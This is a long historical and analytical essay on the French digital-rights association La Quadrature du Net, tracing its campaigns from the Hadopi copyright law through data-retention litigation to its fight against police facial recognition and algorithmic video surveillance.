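# La Quadrature du Net: its founding, its history and its turn to algorithmic surveillance

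## Founding and the fight over the Hadopi copyright law

La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) is a French association that campaigns and goes to court for civil liberties online. Its name means "squaring the net", after the problem of squaring the circle, which mathematicians proved impossible. The founders meant that no state can control the flow of information online, by law or by technology, without damaging public freedoms. The group first became known for opposing the Hadopi copyright law. Since 2019 its best-known work has been against police facial recognition, automated analysis of camera footage and the scoring of welfare recipients.

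Five activists started La Quadrature du Net as an informal collective in March 2008. The group's *History* names them as Christophe Espern, Jérémie Zimmermann, Philippe Aigrain, Gérald Sédrati-Dinet and Benjamin Sonntag. They had met while fighting software patents and DADVSI, a 2006 French law that tightened copyright online, and were more worried by a new wave of bills they saw coming. Several were engineers or ran small technology companies, and Aigrain also wrote about information as a common good. The collective became a formal association in 2013. Benjamin Bayart, a former president of the non-profit internet provider French Data Network, was one of its nine founding members, though many accounts mistakenly list him among the founders of 2008.

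### How the graduated response works

The new group focused on the government's "Creation and Internet" bill, soon known as Hadopi after the authority it was to create. The authority ran the "graduated response", a series of warnings to people whose internet connections had been used for illegal file sharing. The regulator Arcom took over this role in January 2022 and kept the procedure.

The process begins when organizations acting for music and film rights holders monitor peer-to-peer networks, where users' computers send files directly to one another without a central server. Anyone who joins such an exchange can see the other participants' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The organizations record the address and the work, and send both to the authority. The authority asks the internet provider which subscriber was using that address, and the provider returns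 the subscriber's name, postal and email addresses, and telephone number.

A first report brings a warning. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which can annul government decrees, describes the later steps in *Protecting copyright from piracy*. If a new report arrives within six months, Arcom may send a second warning, this time by registered letter or another method that proves delivery. If another report arrives within a year of the second warning, Arcom tells the subscriber that prosecution is possible and may refer the case to a public prosecutor.

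An IP address identifies an internet subscription, but it doesn't show who in the household, or next door, was using it. French law therefore requires subscribers to make sure that no one uses their connection for piracy. Those who fail can be punished for "gross negligence", which is the usual charge. The maximum fine for an individual is €1,500, according to *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025), a study that the regulator Arcom wrote for the National Assembly. Prosecutors can instead pursue the person who shared the files for copyright infringement, which carries up to three years in prison and a €300,000 fine, but they need an investigation to identify that person.

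### The parliamentary fight of 2009

The last step in the original bill was much harsher and involved no judge. Under the provisions reproduced in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2009-580 DC of 10 June 2009* (2009), Hadopi itself could cut off a subscriber's internet access for two months to a year and bar them from signing up with another provider. The subscriber would still have had to pay for the suspended service.

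LQDN first attacked the evidence, which would consist of IP addresses collected by private investigators. A family member, a neighbour on the wifi or malware might be responsible for the recorded activity. The group argued that making subscribers answerable for the security of their connections did not solve this, since few people know how to secure a connection and fewer could prove that they had done so. It also objected to the cost. Its press release *Albanel et l'UMP rament à contre-courant de l'Histoire* (9 March 2009) proposed instead to legalise non-commercial sharing between individuals and pay artists from a pooled "creative contribution", much as radio stations pay for the music they broadcast. In it, LQDN's spokesman, Zimmermann, predicted that the law would be obsolete the day Parliament voted for it.

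On 25 February 2009, La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) called on supporters to turn their websites, blogs and profile pictures black, an idea borrowed from New Zealand, where a similar protest had just helped to delay a similar law. It also asked them to contact their deputies, and maintained an online tool with each deputy's contact details and past positions. The office of the culture minister, Christine Albanel, dismissed the group as "five guys in a garage". LQDN adopted the phrase, and its release of 9 March listed the five guys among the bill's critics, alongside the European Parliament and the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

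On 9 April a nearly empty National Assembly rejected the bill by 21 votes to 15. The government brought it back, and Parliament passed it on 13 May under an emergency procedure, as Horten reported in *French 3-strikes law neutered in surprise judgement* (2009). On 10 June the Constitutional Council, which checks French laws against the constitution, struck out the power to disconnect subscribers. According to *Internet Piracy and the European Political and Legal Orders*, the Council found that the law breached the presumption of innocence because subscribers had to prove that someone else had used their line fraudulently, rather than the authority having to prove their guilt. It also found that the law breached freedom of expression, which by then depended on internet access, and that only a judge could take that access away.

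It is hard to say how much of this was LQDN's doing. The parliamentary opposition argued the constitutional case, while the group made the bill notorious and supplied its opponents with material. The victory was also partial. Hadopi kept the warnings, and a second law in October 2009 let judges order disconnection in addition to a fine. The government abolished that penalty by decree in 2013. Only weeks before, a court in Seine-Saint-Denis had ordered a 15-day suspension, according to the Ministère de la Culture's announcement of the change, *Publication du décret supprimant la peine complémentaire*.

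### Three campaigns in Brussels

The dispute over disconnection had meanwhile reached the European Union, which was revising its telecoms rules in a set of directives called the Telecoms Package. LQDN wanted the package to include "amendment 138", a clause forbidding any restriction of internet users' fundamental rights without a prior court ruling. The European Parliament adopted the clause at first reading, but the Council of Ministers, where the national governments sit, removed it. *The European Political Order and Internet Piracy*, another scholarly account, describes members of the European Parliament from the French opposition taking the dispute to Brussels while the French government gathered allies in the Council to stop them. LQDN lobbied for the clause and publicised every official who supported it, including the European Data Protection Supervisor, who urged legislators in February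 2009 to restore it. The compromise of November 2009 dropped the requirement of a prior court ruling but guaranteed users a "prior, fair and impartial procedure" and the right to go to court afterwards.

The fight over ACTA, the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, ended better for the group. The EU, the United States, Japan and other governments had negotiated the treaty, which dealt with enforcing intellectual property rights, largely in secret. LQDN feared that it would push internet providers into policing their customers, and wanted the European Parliament to refuse consent. It published leaked negotiating drafts and helped citizens lobby their representatives, while street protests spread across Europe in early 2012. On 4 July 2012 the Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, and the EU never joined it.

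Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers carry all traffic without favouring or blocking particular content, services or users. LQDN campaigned with other European digital rights groups to have it written into binding law. In 2015 the EU adopted a regulation that obliges providers to treat traffic equally, but it left two gaps that LQDN had fought. It allows providers to run separate "specialised services" over the same networks, and it does not explicitly ban them from exempting chosen applications from a customer's data allowance.

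### The lawsuit, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, ten years after the first Hadopi law, LQDN and three associations of non-profit internet providers (French Data Network, its federation and Franciliens.net) asked the Conseil d'État to overturn the Prime Minister's refusal to repeal a government decree of 5 March 2010. The warnings depend on this decree, which lets the authority keep a database linking IP addresses, names and pirated works. The groups' main objection had shifted from copyright to the power of an administrative body to lift internet users' anonymity in bulk with no outside check.

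The Conseil d'État first sent a question to the Constitutional Council, which on 20 May 2020 struck down the authority's power to demand "all documents" from operators. LQDN announced that Hadopi was beaten. By eight that evening, it had reread the decision and realised that the warnings could probably continue, since the authority could still obtain subscribers' names and contact details. In its corrected statement, *Hadopi, une victoire de façade* (2020), La Quadrature du Net apologised to everyone who had celebrated too soon and admitted that enthusiasm had made it read the decision less carefully. The Council had also postponed the effect of its ruling to the end of the year, to give Parliament time to amend the code, according to IRIS, a European bulletin of media law.

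When the case returned to the Conseil d'État, the associations turned to European law. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which rules on the meaning of EU law when national courts ask, had held that authorities generally need independent approval before they consult data about people's communications. Hadopi had no such approval, and on 5 July 2021 the Conseil d'État asked the CJEU whether the requirement covered the name behind an IP address. Its questions suggested that checking every request would make Hadopi's task unworkable. LQDN saw this as a plea for a special exception for Hadopi.

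On 30 April 2024, the CJEU ruled that a state may require internet providers to keep everyone's IP addresses, even to pursue minor offences, and that a copyright authority may in principle learn a subscriber's name without prior approval. LQDN admits that it lost on the principle. But the court also set two conditions, and French law met neither.

One concerns how providers store the data. They hold customers' identities, the IP addresses assigned to them, and traffic or location records that can show whom people contact and where they go. Combined, these records reveal a great deal about a person's life. Segregated storage, as the Conseil d'État uses the term, therefore requires providers to keep each kind of data separate, with a secure technical barrier between them, and to connect a name to an IP address only by a method that leaves the barrier intact. It also requires regular checks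 by a public authority other than the one requesting the names.

The CJEU's other condition is that once the authority has twice linked a subscriber's identity to the works in question, it needs the approval of a court or an independent administrative body before it does so a third time. This is because a single film title reveals little about a subscriber, but a series of titles may reveal a lot, and could for example allow an official to guess the subscriber's sexual orientation. Arcom cannot approve its own request, and the check cannot be wholly automatic.

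On 30 April 2026, two years after the CJEU's judgment, the Conseil d'État applied both conditions and found the decree unlawful. The culture ministry had argued that the four main providers already stored their data in the right way. The court answered in its full ruling, *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2026), that no law required them to. No rule required outside approval before the third link either. The court ordered the Prime Minister to repeal the unlawful parts of the decree and refused the ministry's request for a twelve-month delay, but set no financial penalty for non-compliance.

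La Quadrature du Net's *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026) calls the graduated response "stalled" and reduced to "a giant spam machine", and urges the government to accept that the system is finished. The court instead treated the decree as something to repair. Until new rules exist, Arcom may still send the first two warnings. For minor offences, it must establish that the provider stored the data separately before asking for a name. It can skip that check where the facts may amount to serious crime.

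LQDN is right about the ruling's practical effect on the third step. Without an outside body to approve the third link, Arcom cannot lawfully refer a subscriber to a prosecutor after the second warning. Creating such a body might not restore much. Gross negligence is an ordinary offence, and the Conseil d'État noted that for such offences the reviewer must refuse access whenever it would allow precise conclusions about someone's private life. But the ruling does not forbid graduated response as such, and LQDN concedes that the government could try again.

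So far the government has done neither. On 10 September, Rees reported in *Hadopi : Matignon attaqué pour n'avoir pas respecté une décision de justice* (2026) that the Prime Minister had not repealed the provisions more than four months after the ruling. The four associations went back to the Conseil d'État. Musset (2026) reports in *Piratage : le gouvernement laisse traîner une décision de justice* that they are asking the judges to force the government to act.

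### Did the warnings work?

Arcom had argued for the procedure in its December 2025 study, while the ruling was still pending. The number of people using peer-to-peer networks illegally fell from 8.3 million in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2025. Arcom reports that 75% of the subscribers it warns at each stage do not reoffend. In its survey of people who had received a warning, 65% said they had cut down on illegal consumption and 57% said they had turned to legal services.

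LQDN replies that users moved to streaming and direct downloads, where the warnings cannot reach them. It argues that this move was obvious in 2009 and that the law thereby created a market for illegal commercial sites. Arcom's own figures show that 73% of people with illegal habits used peer-to-peer in 2009, but only 18% did in 2025, when 80% used streaming or direct download. (The study gives the 2009 share for streaming and direct download as 23% in its text and 39% in its chart, but the share rose either way.) Faster connections would have drawn people to streaming in any case, and Arcom allows that this may explain part of the fall in reports from rights holders. There is no comparison group to show how much of the decline the warnings caused.

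The 75% figure is weak evidence because Arcom learns of a repeat offence only when rights holders detect the same subscriber on a peer-to-peer network again. A person who switched to an illegal streaming site therefore counts as a success. The survey answers suggest that some people did change their habits, if they told the regulator the truth.

LQDN and Arcom both say that Hadopi deterred peer-to-peer sharing, but they disagree about whether this was worthwhile. In a May 2020 statement, LQDN complained that Hadopi had strongly deterred the public from such sharing and driven people towards a handful of giant platforms. LQDN saw non-commercial sharing between individuals as the healthy part of online culture, which the state had suppressed to the benefit of companies that profit from piracy.

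The procedure now matters much less to piracy as a whole. About a quarter of French internet users still consume culture or sport illegally, which Satellifacts' *Arcom : derrière la stabilité de la consommation illégale de contenus sur internet* (2026) describes as fairly stable. Arcom has put more of its effort into blocking illegal sites, whose audience fell by 35% between 2021 and 2025. Even while defending the warnings, it acknowledged that their cost "may raise legitimate questions" when budgets are tight.

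## How the organisation turned from copyright to surveillance, 2013 to 2019

From 2013 on, LQDN fought a series of French security laws that had little to do with copyright. A military spending law of December 2013 let intelligence services obtain connection data (who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said) from telecoms operators without a judge's approval. An anti-terrorism law of November 2014 let the police order internet providers to block websites, again without a judge. LQDN objected, much as it had to Hadopi, that officials were taking decisions that belonged to a court.

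The intelligence law of 2015 went further. The government presented the bill in March, two months after gunmen killed 17 people in and around Paris, and Parliament passed it in June. It set out which techniques the intelligence services could use, from phone taps to hidden microphones, and created a commission to oversee them, the CNCTR. At a hearing minuted by the Assemblée nationale, a later chair of Parliament's intelligence delegation called the law a major turning point in the control of these techniques. La Quadrature du Net's *Bilan d'activités 2019* (2020) argues instead that the services had used the attacks of 2015 to get their illegal practices written into law. Both sides accepted that the services had been using some techniques without a clear legal basis, but they disagreed about whether to legalise them or stop them.

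### How the black boxes work

The most disputed measure in the law was a set of algorithms that critics called "black boxes". After asking the CNCTR for its opinion, the Prime Minister can order the use of an algorithm on the connection data crossing operators' networks. The order defines the secret patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. At this stage, the intelligence services do not learn anyone's name. If the algorithm finds a match, the Prime Minister can ask the CNCTR for a second opinion and then allow the services to identify the person and collect the data. They must destroy the data after 60 days unless serious evidence confirms the threat.

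The government could therefore say that the system reads no messages and names nobody without a separate decision. LQDN objected that an algorithm has to examine everyone's data to find a few suspects. Even a good algorithm would make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would flag 60,000 innocent people in a population of 60 million, along with perhaps a few hundred real suspects. The separate decision limits the harm, but outsiders can't tell by how much, because the error rates are secret, like the patterns.

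LQDN was thus fighting algorithmic surveillance four years before it launched Technopolice. Parliament first allowed the black boxes as an experiment until the end of 2018, then extended the experiment, and made them permanent in July 2021. The bill behind a 2025 law on drug trafficking included a measure to widen their use. LQDN campaigned against the bill, but Parliament adopted most of the provisions LQDN objected to, according to La Quadrature du Net's *2025 Activity Report* (2026).

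### Six years in court over data retention

French law also required operators to keep every customer's connection data for a year, so that investigators could look back at a suspect's contacts. In 2015 LQDN, French Data Network and its federation challenged this duty before the Conseil d'État. They relied on two CJEU judgments. In 2014 the court had struck down the EU's data retention directive, and in 2016 it ruled that states could not impose blanket retention to fight crime. They argued that France was treating its whole population as suspects in case some of the records later proved useful.

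The government answered that nobody can know in advance whose records will matter. After an attack, investigators can trace the attacker's earlier contacts only if operators have kept the data. It also argued that national security is a matter for each state and lies outside EU law.

The Conseil d'État took almost three years to send the case to the CJEU, which heard it in September 2019. On 6 October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net and Others*, the CJEU rejected the French government's argument that the matter lay outside EU law. It held that states may not make operators keep everyone's traffic and location data as a routine precaution, even to fight serious crime. But it allowed a state to order blanket retention for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or independent body whose decisions are binding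 must be able to review the order.

The judges set similar limits on the black boxes. A state may automatically analyse everyone's connection data only while it faces such a threat, and subject to binding review. The criteria must be specific and reliable, and a human must re-examine each match before the authorities act. The court also allowed states to require that everyone's IP addresses be kept to fight serious crime, and it extended this to minor offences four years later in the Hadopi case. LQDN called the earlier ruling a "victorious defeat".

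The French government then asked the Conseil d'État to disregard the judgment, arguing that the CJEU had exceeded its powers. On 21 April 2021 the Conseil d'État refused, but still gave the government most of what it wanted. It found that the threats facing France justified blanket retention for the time being, provided that the government reassessed them regularly. It ruled blanket retention for ordinary criminal investigations unlawful, but let investigators of serious crime access the data that operators were keeping for national security, which made the prohibition much weaker in practice. The CJEU rejected that reasoning a year later, in an Irish case.

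The associations' clearest victory concerned oversight. The CNCTR could only advise the Prime Minister, and the Conseil d'État ordered the government to make prior review binding. Under a law of July 2021, the Conseil d'État itself now decides whenever the Prime Minister goes against the CNCTR's advice. LQDN lost on the main point, which was mass retention. The litigation forced the state to justify the practice and accept more control over how the data is used, but operators still keep everyone's data under an order that the Prime Minister renews each year.

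### The campaigns of 2018

While the case was still before the Conseil d'État, LQDN tried to broaden the dispute. In June 2018 it brought together 62 associations, non-profit internet providers, academics and activists from 19 EU countries, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Bilan d'activités 2018* (2019). They sent the European Commission an open letter and a series of complaints, asking it to take 17 governments to the CJEU over blanket retention. The court eventually ruled on the question because national judges had referred it, not because the Commission had sued.

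LQDN's larger campaign that year was against companies. It spent six weeks recruiting people for collective complaints against Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft's LinkedIn, and 12,000 joined. LQDN filed the complaints with the CNIL on 25 May 2018, the day the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. (LQDN's *Personal Data* page gives the date as 28 May.) The regulation requires consent to be freely given. LQDN argued that users do not consent freely to targeted advertising if refusing it means losing the service, and that the companies were in effect demanding personal data in exchange for their services.

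The results have been slow and mixed. In January 2019 the CNIL fined Google €50 million over advertising on Android phones, but LQDN regarded this as a response to a parallel complaint by the Austrian group NOYB. LQDN's own complaint concerned YouTube, Gmail and Google Search, and the CNIL passed it to the Irish regulator after Google set up a European headquarters in Dublin. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 9* (2026) records the testimony that Bastien Le Querrec, a legal expert at LQDN, gave under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in March 2026. He put the number of complainants at 10,000 and said that regulators had penalised Microsoft and Amazon. But a Luxembourg court had just annulled Amazon's fine of more than €740 million because of a procedural flaw, although it recognised that the company had broken the rules. The remaining complaints were stuck in Ireland.

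### The strategic review

By the time of these campaigns, LQDN had decided that its usual methods were failing. It published a strategic review in November 2017 and an English version, *La Quadrature is ten years old!* (2018), the following May. In 2016, the group had resolved to spend less time lobbying the French Parliament and more on workshops and public debates. It admitted that it had not managed to do so because it lacked a clear method. Each time a new security bill appeared, its staff analysed the text, met members of Parliament and proposed amendments. The bills passed anyway, and LQDN felt that it only ever had bad news for its supporters.

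LQDN also criticised itself for keeping to "an often abstract speech about the Rule of Law" when the measures it opposed led to the repression of actual people. It proposed to document cases of this repression and use them in its campaigns and lawsuits. Before taking on another bill, it would ask whether lobbying had any chance of success, and use other tactics if Parliament was unlikely to listen.

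The review was equally critical of how the organisation was run. A few founders set the political line, and paid staff often had to wait for instructions from a small board of volunteers who could not keep up. Supporters could help carry out campaigns but had little say in choosing them. In the early years, the founders had felt that anyone who disagreed could start another organisation. LQDN described itself as still mostly male, white and centred on Paris. It therefore decided to admit new members, including some who could represent it elsewhere in France, and to work more closely with movements for migrants' rights, social and environmental justice, and against racism and sexism. However, the founders and the board kept the final say on the political line.

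In La Quadrature du Net's *Rapport moral pour l'année 2017*, Benjamin Bayart and Félix Tréguer, then co-presidents, explained why copyright had been easier to campaign on. Between 2009 and 2012 the group had worked on simple, "almost playful" subjects. Many people shared files, and the opponents were clumsy and easy to dislike. By 2017 the large platforms had absorbed much of what people did online, and the political climate was one of austerity and security. Bayart and Tréguer also warned against idealising the earlier period. Officials now listened to LQDN more than they had in the days of Hadopi and ACTA, even though it mobilised fewer people and frightened those in power less.

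Their explanation is plausible, though they were trying to account for their own difficulties. They do not mention another reason, which is that it is hard to rally people around a harm they cannot see. Hadopi threatened to send warnings to millions of ordinary users, who would know when they received one, but people whose connection data passes through a black box never find out. This may be why the review put so much weight on finding individual cases.

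### From a "non-structure" to an employer

Bayart and Tréguer feared that LQDN's new standing would turn it into a partner of the state, willing to compromise to reach an agreement. LQDN co-founder Jérémie Zimmermann shared that fear and went further, resigning from the association in 2018.

LQDN worked for more than four years without an office, a bank account or any formal structure before registering as an association in early 2013. La Quadrature du Net (2014) announced that Zimmermann, who had been the group's only voice in the media, would step down as coordinator and spokesman at the end of January 2014. The group planned to share the media role and add a campaign manager to its team of seven, which included three interns. It now had a team to pay, and donations fell so far short in 2014 that it publicly warned in December that it might not survive. More than 6,000 people responded,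 as La Quadrature du Net (2015) reported.

Zimmermann argued against this development in *The Squaring of our Lives (Les Quadratures de nos Vies)*. He wrote that budgets, reports, recruitment, meetings and internal conflicts were taking up more and more of the group's life, and that LQDN was starting to resemble the cold institutions it opposed. In his view, it looked better behaved and more predictable from outside, which made it attractive to the media and to authorities wanting "the veneer of democracy". He preferred structures that people could create or destroy overnight as they needed them.

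But Zimmermann also wrote that the informal years had been precarious and had led to mistakes for which he bore much of the blame. The group chose to become an institution after he burned out, partly to protect the people in it. According to the review, the old arrangement had a different flaw, because informality had left power with the founders. The two diagnoses are compatible, since a small group of friends can be quick and inventive and still shut others out. LQDN's later work suggests one advantage of a lasting structure that Zimmermann does not mention. The data retention case took about six years and the Hadopi case nearly seven, and an organisation that its members could dissolve overnight would have struggled to see either through.

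Some thirty people joined as full members after the review. In October 2019 the association adopted new statutes that provided for decisions by consent, and eight volunteers formed a governing college. Seven members resigned during the year, some for lack of time and others because of tensions within the group. The growth that the review had hoped for did not last, and membership fell from 30 in early 2020 to 18 at the end of 2025. The staff grew from six at the time of the review to nine.

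La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) remains short of money. Donations bring in €230,000 to €260,000 a year, roughly half of the €500,000 or so budget given on its *About us* page. Most of the rest comes from foundations, including the Fondation Charles Léopold Mayer, Un Monde par tous, Limelight, the Digital Freedom Fund and Civitates. LQDN lost the support of the Open Society Foundations, a long-standing funder that had supplied 21% of its income in 2018. It ended 2025 with a loss of €49,747.64 and let one fixed-term post lapse.

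La Quadrature du Net's *Règlement financier* (2025) caps company funding at 20% of the budget and bars any money from the big technology firms. The association aims to keep foundations below 40% in total and 15% each. It takes no French public subsidies because a 2021 law requires associations that receive them to sign a pledge to respect republican principles, which LQDN refuses to do. It does allow itself European funding and French research grants.

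### From the internet to the street

The review explains why LQDN changed its methods, but not why it began to study cameras. The best account of that is an interview Tréguer, a political scientist and LQDN activist, gave Marion Lecoquierre in September 2020, published as *Villes sous contrôle et technologisation du maintien de l'ordre* (2021). Tréguer traced the change to the security laws of 2015 and the state of emergency, which the authorities had also used to place environmental activists under house arrest. While working on these, the group gradually realised that police forces were bringing to cities the kind of computer surveillance that states and large companies already practised online.

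The turning point came in late 2017, when LQDN's activists read in the press about Marseille's "Big Data Observatory of Public Tranquillity". The company Engie Ineo was developing it to combine city and state records with data from partners such as telecoms operators and social networks. The software would produce maps and advise the police where to send officers. Given the route of a demonstration, for example, it would identify which stretches the cameras covered and where police would be most useful. LQDN soon found similar projects in other French cities. Tréguer recalled that the French media were then covering facial recognition in China and predictive policing in the United States, but largely ignoring such developments in France.

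In 2018 the group began using France's freedom of information law to obtain tenders and technical specifications for these projects, and held two workshops about the one in Marseille. This work fitted the review well because city projects affected particular places, local residents could join in, and much of the work did not depend on Parliament. But LQDN learned about the Marseille project around the time it was finishing the review, and Tréguer described the campaign as a response to an urgent discovery. The review probably made the group readier to take up the subject without being the reason it did so.

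LQDN's choice between two European laws was the clearest sign that copyright was no longer its priority. In 2018 and early 2019 the EU was debating a Copyright Directive that would push platforms to filter what their users uploaded. Ten years earlier this would have been an obvious campaign for LQDN, and critics reproached it for not taking a leading role. LQDN replied that plenty of well-organised groups were already working on the directive. It had put its effort into opposing, almost alone, a regulation requiring websites to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official request. LQDN was also less hostile to parts of the directive than its history might suggest. It opposed automatic filtering but liked the idea of separate obligations for platforms that rank content to attract attention and sell advertising.

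LQDN's old campaign methods were also drawing less support. In 2019 it asked supporters to telephone members of Parliament about a bill on online hate speech, using the tool it had used so successfully against ACTA. Fewer people responded, and the group wondered in its annual report whether the method was obsolete. It was much more pleased with its new work on city surveillance, though it acknowledged that this work had taken it away from its original mission, which was limited to the internet.

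## The campaign against police facial recognition and automated video surveillance

In September 2019, LQDN and dozens of other organisations launched Technopolice, a campaign to document and resist automated police surveillance in French cities. In their manifesto, they named the projects that worried them. Police in Toulouse, Valenciennes, Strasbourg and Paris were trying out software that analyses camera footage. Saint-Étienne was working with a start-up on street microphones that would alert officers to suspicious noises. In Marseille and Nice, Engie and the defence company Thales were promoting "Safe City" systems, with uses ranging from recognising emotions in public places to predicting crime from linked databases. The groups called for "unyielding resistance" to these projects and proposed no reforms to them.

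Much of the work is local. Volunteers who hear about a new system look through council minutes, then send the town hall the kind of freedom of information request that LQDN has used since 2018. If the town refuses, they can appeal to an independent commission and then to a court. They share what they find on a common forum, and some of it is later used in lawsuits. In 2021 LQDN challenged a project in Orléans that linked street microphones to cameras. The CNIL found the link illegal in September 2023 but did not condemn the microphones themselves (La Quadrature du Net, 2024). New groups formed in Paris and Lyon around the 2024 Olympics, but La Quadrature du Net (2025) admitted that it was hard to mobilise people locally.

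### Recognising faces and detecting behaviour

Facial recognition software is used to identify people. It locates a face in an image, marks points on it, and turns its features into a series of numbers. It then compares these with the numbers for the faces in a database and lists the closest matches. As with the black boxes, even a tiny error rate matters when the database is large. At one false match per million comparisons, a search through ten million photographs would bring up about ten strangers.

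Algorithmic video surveillance (VSA) looks for objects or behaviour and does not need to know anyone's name. The software picks out people, vehicles and objects, follows them from frame to frame and applies a rule, such as raising an alert when someone enters a closed area or when a bag has stayed in the same place for several minutes. Some products can also follow a person through hours of recordings. La Quadrature du Net's *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022) gives the example of Roubaix, which had bought the Israeli program BriefCam for this purpose.

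Whether algorithmic video surveillance (VSA) processes biometric data matters in law because the police may process such data only when absolutely necessary. Data is biometric if it comes from analysing someone's body or behaviour and makes it possible to identify that person uniquely. The government maintains that software looking for crowds or abandoned bags does not process such data. In a brief to members of Parliament, La Quadrature du Net (2023) argued that VSA is biometric too, since it can single out one person in a crowd by how they look or move, and the police can then stop them. This argument is persuasive for software that follows someone from camera to camera, but much less so for software that estimates how crowded a platform is.

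### School gates and drones

LQDN's first court victory against facial recognition concerned two secondary schools, Les Eucalyptus in Nice and Ampère in Marseille. In December 2018 the regional council approved a trial of gates that would compare pupils' faces with stored photographs to help staff keep out intruders. Only pupils who agreed would take part. LQDN sued alongside a parents' federation, a teachers' union and the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH).

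On 27 February 2020 the Marseille administrative court annulled the decision. It held that the region had no power to organise the supervision of pupils, which was a matter for the schools. It also found that the pupils could not freely consent because they were under the school's authority, and that the region had not shown that badges would be inadequate. These were strong reasons against the gates, but two of the three depended on the gates being in schools, so the ruling did little to restrict the police.

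The dispute over drones began during the first Covid lockdown, when the Paris police used them to check whether people were obeying the rules. LQDN and the LDH argued that the drones could film people closely enough to identify them, and that no legal text allowed the police to collect such data. On 18 May 2020 the Conseil d'État agreed and ordered the police to stop. The police then added software that blurred people's images before officers saw them, and went on filming demonstrations. LQDN sued again. On 22 December the Conseil d'État ruled that blurring did not solve the problem, since the drones still sent the original images to a police server.

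LQDN had won both cases because no law authorised police camera drones, so the government sought one. The Constitutional Council struck out its first attempt in May 2021 for lack of safeguards, but accepted most of a second version, which became law in January 2022. Police may now fly camera drones for listed purposes with a prefect's permission. The litigation did secure limits that police had not faced before, including the need for prior permission.

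### The police file and the collective complaint

Facial recognition was already in routine use in the TAJ, the French police file of people named in criminal investigations. It covers people whom prosecutors never charged or whom courts acquitted, as well as victims and missing persons. The file holds 17 million suspects and 48 million victims, according to Saintoul, in *Reconnaissance faciale et fichier de traitement des antécédents judiciaires*, a written question to the interior minister. Investigators can submit a picture of an unknown face, perhaps from a shop camera, and the software searches the photographs of suspects and missing persons. (LQDN describes a figure of 16.9 million as photographs in its guide to identity checks and as suspects' records in La Quadrature du Net's *Le fichier de traitement des antécédents judiciaires*, so it is unclear how many faces are searchable.)

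The police rely on a 2012 decree, which lets them store photographs with the technical characteristics needed for facial recognition. The decree does not specify who may run a search, for which offences or under what supervision. LQDN asked the Conseil d'État to overturn the government's refusal to repeal this part of the decree. It argued that a brief mention could not authorise such an intrusive technique, and that the searches were not absolutely necessary.

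The Conseil d'État rejected the case on 26 April 2022. It reasoned that officers could not compare a face with millions of photographs by hand, so the software could be absolutely necessary for finding offenders. It also considered the existing safeguards sufficient. The first argument shows that the police need software to search the whole file, but not that they need to search the whole file for every type of offence.

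LQDN also argues that the CJEU contradicted the ruling in 2023 by holding that police may not systematically take biometric data from everyone they have serious grounds to suspect. But that case, from Bulgaria, was about collecting the data rather than searching it, so it raises more doubt about how photographs enter the TAJ than about how investigators may use them afterwards.

LQDN next tried the CNIL. Between May and September 2022, 15,248 people authorised it to complain on their behalf against the interior ministry. In La Quadrature du Net's *15248 people file a complaint against the Technopolice*, the group described three complaints:

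- The TAJ complaint attacked the size of the file, its errors and the use of facial recognition.
- The camera complaint held the ministry responsible for the spread of street cameras, because it subsidised them and its prefects approved them without explaining why each was needed.
- The third complaint concerned the TES, a central database with a photograph of almost everyone who applies for an identity card or passport. LQDN argued that the state could store the data on each card's chip instead.

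The complaints have achieved little so far. In October 2024 the CNIL reprimanded the interior and justice ministries because too many TAJ records were wrong or out of date, which was one of LQDN's criticisms. But in March 2026, three and a half years after receiving the complaint about facial recognition, the CNIL was still examining it.

### The Olympics trial

Parliament first authorised VSA in a law of 19 May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics. The law allowed the police and transport operators to use it at sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The trial was to last until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games. The law ruled out facial recognition, and a person had to check each alert before anyone acted on it.

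A decree allowed the software to detect eight things: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people entering closed areas, people on the ground after a fall, sudden crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. An official evaluation committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a former senior judge at the Conseil d'État, found that results varied widely by type of detection, operator and camera position. The software did best at detecting people in closed areas and, less consistently, movement in the wrong direction. Its estimates of crowd density were uneven, and it was poor at detecting sudden crowd movements. Abandoned objects produced many false alarms. For fires, falls and weapons, the software either performed poorly or met too few real incidents for a firm conclusion.

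Supporters and opponents drew opposite lessons from this. *Amendement N°CL318*, a Socialist proposal by Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues to end the trial, said the evaluations had shown it to be plainly ineffective. A rapporteur for the 2030 Winter Olympics bill told an Assemblée nationale committee that operators had had too little time to choose and adjust the software, so nobody could draw definitive conclusions. That explanation may well be right for some of the detections, and it would justify testing those again against a standard for success fixed in advance, but it is a poor argument for using the software in more places.

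Parliament nevertheless extended the trial several times:

1. In early 2025 it added an extension to a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council removed this on 24 April because it had no connection with the original bill.
2. A law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Games revived the trial until 31 December 2027, as a summary from the Assemblée nationale records.
3. The government then proposed a longer extension in a security bill known as RIPOST. The law committee deleted it by adopting the Socialist amendment, but the extension returned in the final text.

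The Constitutional Council upheld most of the RIPOST law on 14 August 2026, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that Article 50 extends the trial to 2030 and no longer limits it to events. The authorities may now use VSA around buildings and public places that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. They can authorise it for three months at a time and renew it for as long as the threat persists. LQDN calls this a strategy of "small steps". The description fits, since the trial has outlived the Games that justified it and could now become almost permanent in some places.

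### What the law allowed in December 2026

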